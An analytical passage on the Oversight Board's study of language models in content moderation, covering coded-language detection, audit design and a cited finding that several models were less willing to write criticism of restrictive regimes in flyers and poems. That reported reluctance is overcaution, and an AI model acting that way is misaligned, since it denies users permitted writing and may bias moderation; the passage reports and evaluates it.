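The Oversight Board is now studying how platforms should use language models for these decisions. In March 2026, its four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded to Meta's plans in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They expected benefits such as fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". This warning is too broad for codes that are already well known, since Gemini 3 Flash detected 92% of harmful sentences containing recent Chinese expressions.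 It is more accurate for quotations, reclaimed slurs and very new codes.

Models may also have political biases that affect moderation. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that several leading models were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive political regimes when asked to write things like flyers and poems. A model that is less likely to write such criticism might also be more likely to flag it wrongly, although the evaluation didn't test that.

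On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will lead to industry-wide guidance. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and has asked the public how platforms should route posts, when they should escalate them to people, and how to test and audit the models. A useful audit for coded language would include posts the system never flagged, use labelers who know the relevant codes, and report misses and wrongful removals separately for each language.
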